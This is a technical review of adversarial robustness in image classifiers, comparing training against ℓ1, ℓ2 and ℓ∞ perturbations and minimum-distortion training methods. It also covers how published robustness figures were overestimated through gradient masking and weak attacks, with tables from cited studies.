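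The ratio of ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distance helps to explain the difference. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, this ratio can be between 1 and 28. The ratio of the mean distances is about 15 for the ordinary network but only 3.4 after ℓ∞ training, which suggests that large changes to a few pixels are enough to fool the trained network. On CIFAR-10 the ratio stays at about 30, with a maximum of 55, so the changes remain spread over many values. A threshold at 8/255 would give little protection on photographs, because few of their values are near zero.

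The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network also accounts for most of FAB's lead over PGD in the ℓ2 averages given earlier. Without that network, the gap shrinks from 9.4 points to 3.4.

### Transfer between attack types on ImageNet

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared more kinds of attack and a range of budgets for each. They trained ResNet-50 networks on full-size images from 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, changes to the image's JPEG representation, and elastic deformations, which shift pixels smoothly. They then tested every network against 32 attacks, with six or seven budgets per type. Each attack targeted a random wrong class.

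Networks trained in ℓ2 were slightly less accurate than those trained in ℓ∞ under ℓ∞ attacks, and more accurate under all the other attacks. This held at every budget where ℓ∞ training helped. Kang and colleagues take this as some evidence that ℓ2 is the better norm to train in.

The inclusions probably account for part of this result. On the 0–255 scale, Kang and colleagues compared ℓ2 budgets of 300 to 4,800 with ℓ∞ budgets of 1 to 16. Their images have 150,528 values, so √n is about 388, and an ℓ2 budget of 300 allows every ℓ∞ change up to 0.77. The ℓ2-trained network therefore had to resist most of the changes that the ℓ∞-trained one did, along with many others. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are further apart. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows every ℓ∞ change only up to 2.3/255, well short of the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

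Training on large elastic deformations made networks more robust to those deformations but lowered accuracy under every other type of attack. Kang and colleagues also show that a poor choice of budgets can create an apparent difference between attack types. When they deliberately mismatched the budget ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. All their attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking could have inflated some of the scores.

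*Auto-ART* (2026) also reports lower robustness outside ℓ∞ for ten networks from RobustBench. Their worst accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to ℓ∞-trained networks. The size of such a drop depends on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets.

### Training on several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Their example has two equally likely classes, y = 1 and y = −1. One feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are each normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small.

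Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. Small ℓ∞ changes don't affect a classifier that uses only x₀, but an ℓ1 change of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the other features is right 97.7% of the time, because their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100. Reversing that average takes an ℓ1 change of 400, but an ℓ∞ change of only 0.04.

Combining x₀ with the d other features doesn't make a classifier robust to both attacks. If an ℓ∞ attack subtracts 2η from each of those d features in an input with y = 1, and an ℓ1 attack flips the sign of x₀ in an input with y = −1, the two altered inputs have exactly the same distribution. Any classifier that is right about one is therefore wrong about the other. Averaged over the two attacks, its error rate is at least 50%, no better than always guessing the same class. Tramèr and Boneh stress that real data is more complicated,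 so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for images.

On CIFAR-10 the measured cost is modest. They used budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 7.8 in ℓ1:

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The "max" network is 5.3 points less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks and 3.7 points less accurate against ℓ1 attacks than the networks trained for those norms alone. On unaltered images, it is less than a point below the ℓ∞-trained network. Its 61.1% accuracy is about five points below the best a network could reach without any trade-off. An attack that split its budget between the two norms lowered accuracy further, to 58.0%. Training also takes longer, because each added norm needs its own attack on every image.

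ℓ1 attacks were a practical obstacle. The standard ℓ1 version of PGD changes one value per step, which is too slow for training. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE attack changes all the values with the largest gradients at once.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also found gradient masking on MNIST, which often persisted even after they searched a wide range of settings for the "max" and "avg" strategies. Some networks looked reasonably robust to gradient-based attacks but failed against the Boundary Attack and Schott and colleagues' decision-based attack.

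Union accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under all the tested norms, has improved with newer methods but remains low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to one or more of several specialised subnetworks. It reports 18.2% union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-100, where two earlier methods reached 15.9% and 15.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes it reaches 39.7%, compared with 73.6% on unaltered images.

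Union accuracy can include a norm whose test is redundant. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, reports CIFAR-10 results at two sets of budgets. The first set is ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5 and ℓ1 12. Any ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, which is within the ℓ2 budget, so an exact ℓ2 attack would make the ℓ∞ test redundant. The second set is 8/255, 1.5 and 12. Its ℓ∞ changes can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the ℓ∞ test covers changes that the ℓ2 test excludes.

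### Newer sparse and ℓ1 attacks

For a long time, attacks that change only a few input values were weaker than ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, so older claims of robustness in ℓ0 and ℓ1 deserve more doubt. For example, σ-zero, an ℓ0 attack that scored far higher than the adapted PGD in AttackBench, was published only in 2025.

An ℓ1 attack doesn't have to concentrate its change on a few values. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and also capped the change to any single value, enforcing both limits at every step of three attacks (APGD, SLIDE and FMN). Clipping the finished perturbation instead gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower, because the change removed by clipping could not be moved to other values.

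Across 18 combinations of ordinary network and attack, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate when the change to each pixel value was capped at 32/255 or less. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ1 budget of 20, APGD fooled the network on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. The changes capped at 4/255 also fit within the standard ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet.

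Adversarially trained networks varied more, and no single cap suited all of them. For an ℓ∞-trained network, the natural cap is its training budget. If an ℓ1 attack succeeds under that cap, it has found an error that the network was trained to resist, even though the attack used a different norm. If it succeeds only with larger changes to single values, the error lies outside what training covered. The same check works for any minimum-distortion attack in ℓ2 or ℓ1. Measuring the ℓ∞ size of each adversarial example shows whether it contradicts the original claim. However, a large ℓ∞ size doesn't show that the network is robust within its budget, because the attack wasn't designed to keep that size small.

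## Does training on minimum-distortion examples work better?

Standard adversarial training uses the same ε for every image. The alternative is to train on each image's nearest adversarial example, so the size of the change depends on how far the image is from being misclassified. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way are about as robust as PGD-trained ones at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In ℓ∞, one such method looked competitive in its designers' tests, but AutoAttack found errors that those tests had missed.

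### Training on DDN examples

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, proposed the DDN attack and a way to train with it. For each batch, DDN spends 100 steps searching for the closest adversarial example to every image, and the network learns to label those examples correctly. If an example is further from its image than a cap ε, training first pulls it back to distance ε.

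The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 1 shows how DDN training differs from PGD training. Its nearest ℓ2 error is at distance 0.2. With ε = 0.1, DDN training shortens the change to 0.1, which is the same change PGD would make. With ε = 0.5, DDN training uses the error at 0.2, while PGD continues to 0.5, where the score is −1.5. For a linear classifier, then, the two methods differ only on images with an error within distance ε.

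The caps were 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network was a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, which trained on unaltered images for 200 epochs and then on DDN examples for 30 more. Rony and colleagues compared their networks with those of Mądry and colleagues. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and DDN on every image and kept the smallest change. These are the resulting robust accuracies:

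| Dataset and ℓ2 test budget | Ordinary | Mądry, PGD training | DDN training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained networks were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But Mądry and colleagues trained their networks in ℓ∞, so the table compares two norms as much as two training attacks. The true lead on MNIST is probably even larger, because ℓ∞ training adds very little ℓ2 robustness there, but the lead doesn't show that PGD examples are worse to train on.

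Testing with DeepFool alone would have reversed the MNIST ranking. It found a median distance of 5.29 for the PGD-trained network and 4.18 for the DDN-trained one, while the three attacks together found 1.83 and 2.55, respectively.

### MMA training and the gradient of the margin

Ding and colleagues set out to maximise the distances directly. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, minimises

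$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d^*(x_i)\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} L_{\text{CE}}(\theta, x_j, y_j).$$

The first sum covers the images that the network classifies correctly. Each image adds the amount by which its distance to the nearest error falls short of a limit, d_max, or nothing if the distance is at least d_max. Misclassified images have no such distance to enlarge, so training applies ordinary cross-entropy to them, with weight β.

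The obstacle is that d*(x) is itself the result of a search, and the set it searches changes with the parameters. Ding and colleagues found a way round this. Let M(δ, θ) be the highest wrong score minus the correct score at x + δ, so that M is zero on the decision boundary, and let δ* be the smallest change that causes an error. If M is smooth and δ* is unique, then in ℓ2

$$\nabla_\theta\, d^*(x) = -\frac{1}{\|\nabla_\delta M(\delta^*, \theta)\|_2}\;\nabla_\theta M(\delta^*, \theta).$$

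(Their proposition omits the minus sign, but the first-order condition in their proof requires it.) Suppose a small update lowers M at the old nearest error by an amount a. That point is now on the correct side of the boundary. An attack has to go further until M has risen by a, and the extra distance is a divided by the slope of M. In the linear example, where the slope is 5, raising the constant b by 0.1 lowers M by 0.1 and moves the nearest error from 0.20 to 0.22.

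Gradient descent on the loss at the nearest error therefore increases the distance to that error. A weaker result covers ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm, which are not smooth. In these cases, some direction in parameter space lowers the loss at δ*, and moving the parameters that way increases the distance.

Training on minimum-distortion examples prevents a network from lowering its loss just by becoming more confident, as it can in fixed-budget training. With two classes, the network gives each a probability of one half at the nearest error, so the cross-entropy there is always log 2, or about 0.69, however confident the network is elsewhere. The network can lower the loss at that point only by moving the decision boundary.

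The working algorithm makes several approximations. The gradient of M was unstable, so Ding and colleagues replaced the highest wrong score with a smooth combination of all the wrong scores. The smooth version of M reaches zero where the correct class has a probability of one half, which can happen before the prediction changes. To find that point, the algorithm runs PGD using the distance found for the same image in the previous epoch as the perturbation budget, then takes ten bisection steps along the direction PGD found.

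Training only on these points made the loss surface very flat, which weakened the PGD search. Adding a loss on unaltered images, with a weight of one third, made the surface steeper. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.1% to 84.4%, even though the added loss trained on them directly, and average robust accuracy rose by about a point. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the stronger attacks that the network then faced during training.

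### MMA against PGD training

Ding and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, a WRN-28-4, so this comparison with PGD is better controlled than the one for DDN. They attacked each network with ten PGD runs of its own and with the PGD examples computed on 31 other networks. TRADES is a published network that they downloaded. Budgets and limits are in units of 1/255:

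| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ 4 | ℓ∞ 8 | ℓ∞ 12 | ℓ∞ 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| PGD, ε = 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| PGD, ε = 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| PGD, ε rising slowly to 24 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% |
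| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% |

MMA is much less sensitive to d_max than PGD training is to ε. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowered MMA's ordinary accuracy by about four points, while raising ε from 8 to 16 lowered PGD training's by 16 points. At ε = 24, PGD training failed, with accuracy near the 10% of random guessing. Increasing the budget from zero over 50 epochs prevented this failure, so avoiding it doesn't require a separate budget for each image.

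The MMA network with d_max = 32 has robust accuracy below 1% at 32/255, so few distances can have reached the limit at which training stops enlarging them.

To see which images benefit, Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 distance from each of 500 training images to the nearest error, estimated with a 1,000-step DDN attack. At the end of PGD training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of an error, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. They describe PGD training as giving up on hard images while pushing easy ones beyond 2.5. However, 2.5 is five times the usual ℓ2 test budget for CIFAR-10, and their theory predicts problems for PGD training when ε is large. The result doesn't show that PGD training leaves as many images this close to an error at an ordinary budget.

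MMA helped less on MNIST. In ℓ∞, PGD training with a slowly rising budget did as well as MMA. In ℓ2, PGD training reached 44.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 3, compared with about 40% for MMA, but MMA lost almost no accuracy on unperturbed images.

### The same networks under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein later tested the MMA network with d_max = 32. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 41.4%, below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' network. The earlier tests were not weak in general:

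| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Tests by Ding and colleagues | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 47.2% | 41.4% |

(AutoAttack's budget for TRADES was 0.031, just below 8/255.) The results agree to within a point on the first two networks but differ by almost six points on the MMA network. The MMA network's small lead over PGD training with ε = 8 is therefore unlikely to be real. Its larger lead at 12/255 and 16/255 is also in doubt because it rests on the same tests.

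Most of the errors appear only when an attack targets specific wrong classes. APGD with the ratio of score differences left the MMA network with 50.3% accuracy when it had no target and 41.7% when it tried nine targets in turn. The same change lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 1.8 points. An earlier warning sign was that examples computed on other networks fooled the MMA network on 3% of images where PGD run directly on it had failed. Ding and colleagues thought gradient masking was unlikely because a gradient-free attack found nothing that PGD had missed, but they ran that attack on only 100 images.

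MMA kept its advantage over Mądry and colleagues' network on MNIST, with 91.4% against 88.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the networks trained on minimum-distortion examples passed the test almost unchanged, but they were no more robust than the PGD-trained ones. These are Croce and Hein's results at a budget of 0.5:

| Network and training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, PGD | 90.8% | 69.2% |
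| Rice, PGD | 88.7% | 67.7% |
| Rony, DDN | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Ding, MMA | 88.0% | 66.1% |

AutoAttack lowered the published figure by 1.2 points for the DDN network and 0.1 points for the MMA network. Targeted attacks made little difference to either, so the weakness of the ℓ∞ MMA network is not common to all networks trained on minimum-distortion examples. The DDN network leads Mądry and colleagues' network by 11.5 points but trails PGD-trained networks tested in ℓ2 by one to three points. The four networks come from different groups and differ in more than the training attack, so gaps this small aren't enough to show which attack is better for training.

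### Training with SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues followed a similar recipe with their own attack. They trained a WRN-28-10 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then for 60 more on SuperDeepFool examples, with at most six iterations of the attack and an ℓ2 cap of 2.6. The network classified 90.8% of unaltered images correctly, against 89.0% for the DDN-trained network of Rony and colleagues. Five attacks gave these median ℓ2 distances:

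| Attack | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained |
|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| DDN | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| FAB | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| ALMA | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| FMN | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Four of the attacks give closely matching results on both networks and show a gain of 37% to 49%. SuperDeepFool found the smallest median distortion on the network trained against it, so the network had not merely learned to resist that attack.

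FMN gives the same median for both networks, so it shows no gain. ALMA's result proves that the DDN-trained network's true median is at most 0.71, about half of FMN's figure. For the other network, FMN's figure is about 40% too high. FMN's larger error on the DDN-trained network, the weaker of the two, hid the whole difference between them, so an evaluator who had only FMN would have concluded that the choice of training attack made no difference. The identical figures could also be a reporting mistake, because another table in the same paper gives FMN's median on the DDN-trained network as 1.10.

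Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images at several budgets:

| Test budget | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% | 5.0 |
| ℓ2 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% | 0.6 |
| ℓ2 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% | 2.2 |
| ℓ∞ 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% | 8.5 |
| ℓ∞ 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% | 7.8 |

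(The paper's text gives the difference at 8/255 as 8.4 points.) At the standard ℓ2 budget, the gain is six images in a thousand.

### A higher median with the same accuracy at 0.5

If training moves an image's nearest error from a distance of 0.73 to 1.01, an attack with a budget of 0.5 fails either way. The median distance can therefore rise a lot without any image's distance crossing 0.5.

The cap may explain why the gain appears at such large distances. DDN training pulled every example back to a distance of at most 1, while SuperDeepFool training allowed changes up to 2.6 and so also trained the network on errors between 1 and 2.6. This would also fit the ℓ∞ results, because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which reaches the distances where the SuperDeepFool-trained network has its advantage.

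However, the accuracy at 0.5 looks odd for the network trained without DDN. That network loses 3.4 points from 0.3 to 0.4, 11.6 from 0.4 to 0.5, and 4.2 from 0.5 to 0.6, while the DDN-trained network loses between five and six points with each step of 0.1. A robustness curve can bend like this, but nothing in the training gives a reason to expect a bend at that point, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues don't comment on it. If the accuracy at 0.5 is too low, or those at 0.3 and 0.4 are too high, the gain at small budgets is larger or smaller than it seems. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone could produce differences of one or two points.

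The medians may also exaggerate the gain. Rony and colleagues found a median of 0.82 for their own network with the DDN attack, not 0.73. If the two AutoAttack curves are extended in a straight line from their last two points, accuracy falls to 50% at about 0.80 for the DDN-trained network and 0.93 for the other. This rough estimate suggests a gain of perhaps a sixth in the median if misclassified images count as zero.

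### The missing PGD-trained network

None of these results shows that SuperDeepFool examples are better for training than PGD examples. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared their network only with the DDN-trained one, reasoning that the DDN-trained network had already proved more robust than a PGD-trained one. But the PGD-trained network in that earlier comparison was Mądry and colleagues', which was trained in ℓ∞. A fair test needs a WRN-28-10 trained with PGD in ℓ2 on the same data, with the same number of epochs and the same budget.

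Even in the comparison with DDN, the two networks differ in three ways: the attack used in training, the cap (2.6 instead of 1) and the number of adversarial epochs (60 instead of 30). Any of these could have produced the larger median. PGD training with a bigger ε also lowers accuracy at small budgets and raises it at large ones, so a PGD-trained network with ε = 2.6 might show a similar gain. At a budget of 0.5, the new network's accuracy is 68.1%, between the 67.7% and 69.2% of the two PGD-trained networks, though it was measured on a smaller sample of images.

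One result does support the claim that training changed the network itself. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured how sharply a network's output curves near an image, relative to the size of its gradient. The average was 74 for an ordinary network, 4.3 for the DDN-trained one and 1.7 for the one trained with their method. Gradient masking often comes with a sharply curved loss surface, so the low value makes it less likely that the attacks missed smaller perturbations that would have changed the network's prediction.

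### The case for and against a budget per image

Ding and colleagues argue that images differ in how much change they can tolerate, so a single ε is too small for some and too large for others. Basing each image's budget on its distance to the nearest error avoids the need for a single ε. But that distance depends on the current network, which may misclassify a clear image after a small change, so a small budget doesn't always mean that the image is ambiguous.

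Another objection concerns the loss. A made-up pair of images shows the problem, for a two-class network whose log-odds for the correct class fall by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-error distance | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss at the PGD example, ε = 0.5 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Loss at the nearest error | 0.69 | 0.69 |

PGD training concentrates on A, the only one of the two that fails at a budget of 0.5. Training on nearest errors gives both the same loss, so it puts as much weight on moving B's error from 0.9 to 1.2 as on A. Moving B's error raises the average distance but doesn't improve accuracy at 0.5. Ding and colleagues would reply that A's PGD example lies deep inside the wrong class, so lowering the loss there may not move the nearby boundary. Both effects are plausible, and the similar ℓ2 results under AutoAttack suggest that neither dominates at 0.5.

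Training on a single nearby point also gives up the guarantee behind PGD training, which depends on the highest loss anywhere within the budget. Rony and colleagues concede this, but they answer that PGD only approximates that maximum, so the two methods have to be compared by experiment.

The compute needed to train on minimum-distortion examples depends on the search used to find them. DDN training computed 100 gradients per image at each step, while Mądry and colleagues used seven on CIFAR-10. To limit this computation, Rony and colleagues began with 200 ordinary epochs. MMA's search takes much less compute than DDN's because it uses ten PGD steps and a bisection that needs no gradients.

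These methods still require choosing a budget. DDN and SuperDeepFool training impose a cap, and for images whose nearest adversarial example lies beyond it, they train at a fixed distance, as PGD training does. MMA drops such images from its adversarial loss, and its results depend less on where the cap is set. Someone who needs robustness at one known budget may have little reason to prefer any of the three.

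## How large have the overestimates been, and what gives them away?

Published robustness figures for image classifiers have been too high by amounts ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 60 points. The largest errors all come from defences other than standard adversarial training with PGD. The designers of those defences tested them with attacks that couldn't search properly for adversarial examples. A few simple checks expose many of these failures, but a network can pass the checks and still be much less robust than it appears.

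### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. They chose papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. They kept each paper's own norm and budget, so a successful attack directly contradicted the paper's claim.

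Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that comes from the design of a defence and not from what the network learned. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. These are some of the accuracies under attack:

| Defence | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
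| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change this code, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to step in. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the image through the real encoding to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with the pixel value. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

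Random resizing changes the gradient each time the network runs. The attack therefore averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for PGD training, and concluded that the adversarially trained network's gradients were not obfuscated. The network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, compared with 30% for a network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding. The second network had been trained against a weaker attack, designed for the encoding, and had not learned to resist the stronger one.

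The only other defence whose reported accuracy held up was a variant of adversarial training, with about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. PGD training gives over 70% at the same budget.

### Forty-nine networks under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, including the PGD-trained ones discussed earlier. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight.

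Croce and Hein do not group the networks by type. A rough grouping by the method named in each paper's title gives these drops, in percentage points:

| Kind of defence | Networks | Median drop | Largest drop | Drops above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-step PGD training | 9 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with extra data, a cheaper attack or the TRADES loss | 11 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 0 |
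| Training on minimum-distortion examples | 4 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Certified training | 2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Other new objectives, training examples or network designs | 23 | 15.2 | 64.3 | 13 |

The median drop for standard PGD training was 4.0 points, slightly above the median of 3.6 for the other 40 networks combined. Its mean drop was much smaller than theirs, 4.4 points against 11.9, because all the collapses were among the other networks.

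The drop in accuracy also depends on how hard the original researchers tried to break their own network. The one network whose accuracy AutoAttack failed to lower had already been tested against a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and the two results differ by 0.03 points.

Comparing two networks gives an idea of what adversarial training itself contributed. Both use a replacement for the cross-entropy loss, but only one was adversarially trained. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 43.5% on one and 0% on the other. The table doesn't label them, but the first is probably the adversarially trained one, since it is also less accurate on unaltered images (80.9% against 93.5%).

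Adversarial training did not always prevent large overestimates. Five of the networks that lost more than 20 points were trained with variants that choose or label the training examples in new ways, such as feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training. On these five, APGD with cross-entropy left between 57% and 71% accuracy, while targeted APGD left between 30% and 38%, and FAB between 29% and 39%. Either a minimum-distortion attack such as FAB or a fixed-budget attack with a better loss and a choice of targets, such as targeted APGD, would have exposed the overestimates.

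The same holds across all 49 networks. FAB gave a lower accuracy than targeted APGD on only five, and by at most 2.4 points. Targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while FAB was once 59 points behind, on a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network. This design keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the output discontinuous. FAB left accuracy at 79.3%, while Square, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.4%.

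Networks that make random choices at test time fared worse than the others. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on such networks, averaging 20 gradients for each APGD step in three of them. In the other six, the randomness had little influence, so they did not average. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven tests and by more than 25 in three. FAB is a poor choice for these networks because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random variation can undo the error. On one network, accuracy was 63.1% under FAB and 9.9% under the combined attacks.

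### Thirteen more after the guidelines

Overestimates continued after Carlini and colleagues published advice on testing defences in 2019. In 2020, Tramèr and others re-tested 13 later defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test, and found that the robustness of all 13 had been overestimated. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), who cite this result in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, attribute the neglect of the guidelines to the difficulty of applying them. But some mistakes were basic. One of the flawed evaluations they mention used only ten steps of PGD, and another only seven.

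### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. In each case, two results rank in an order that would be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the gradient-based attack worked properly.

An iterative attack should fool the model on at least as many images as a single-step attack with the same budget. If FGSM does better than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

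White-box attacks, which use the network's weights and gradients, should also beat black-box attacks, which use only its outputs or examples made on another network. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse is a sign that robustness has been overestimated. This sign was already present in the original tests of thermometer encoding, where examples made on another network cut accuracy to 67% but the white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

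Square did better than the three gradient-based attacks on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, but only by 0.6 to 5.6 points. The gradient-based attacks had missed some errors, but the defences had not collapsed.

True robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so if an attack finds fewer errors at a larger budget, it must be missing some. Accuracy may stay level over a small range of budgets, but a much larger budget should clearly lower it.

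With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image, since it could replace the image with one from another class. A minimum-distortion attack checks this automatically. If it finds no misclassified version of an image, the attack has failed, and the result is no evidence about robustness. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed in this way on most digits for the MNIST network with certified training.

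Finally, random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, should not find errors that gradient-based attacks miss. Finding such an error is much more informative than finding none. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image a weight of 1, and the correct class leads by 200ε. FGSM can lower the lead by 3,072ε, so it needs only about a fifteenth of the budget to cause an error. Random changes drawn uniformly from the budget shift the lead by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 32ε. Causing an error would take a shift of more than six standard deviations, which 100,000 draws will almost certainly not produce.

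Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD step sizes suggests that another sign of overestimated robustness is PGD working best with a step of twice the budget. Such a step moves the image from one edge of the allowed region to the other, and it was usually a bad setting. It worked best mainly on networks that appear to mask their gradients, where PGD with such large steps amounts to a partly informed random search.

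### Faults in the attack and their repairs

The warning signs show that something is wrong but often not what. Pintor and colleagues divide the possible faults into six, with an automatic test for each:

| Fault | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or numerically unusable | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average the loss over random draws |
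| The attack discards a success | It passes through an error but returns a final point that is not one | Keep the best point |
| The attack stops too early | The loss is still improving over the last ten steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | Its examples fool a simplified copy of the network but not the real one | Include every component in the attack |
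| The attack gets stuck in a flat region | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The tests for noise and for early stopping each compute a single number. Let L₀ be the loss at the image and L₁ to L₁₀₀ the losses at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. The noise test computes

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

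and raises an alarm at 0.1. The test for early stopping tracks the best loss so far, and divides the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run. It raises an alarm at 1%. Suppose an attack that lowers its loss goes from 2.00 to 0.50 in 100 steps, and had reached 0.53 after 90. The last ten steps brought 0.03 of a total improvement of 1.50, or 2%, so the attack should run for longer.

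Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks) could discard successful adversarial examples. An evaluator could therefore overestimate robust accuracy even when using a standard attack with sensible settings.

They applied the tests and repairs to seven defences that earlier work had mostly shown to be weak, with 100 images for each. These are the robust accuracies:

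| Defence | Original test | Better of two APGD runs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-WTA | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

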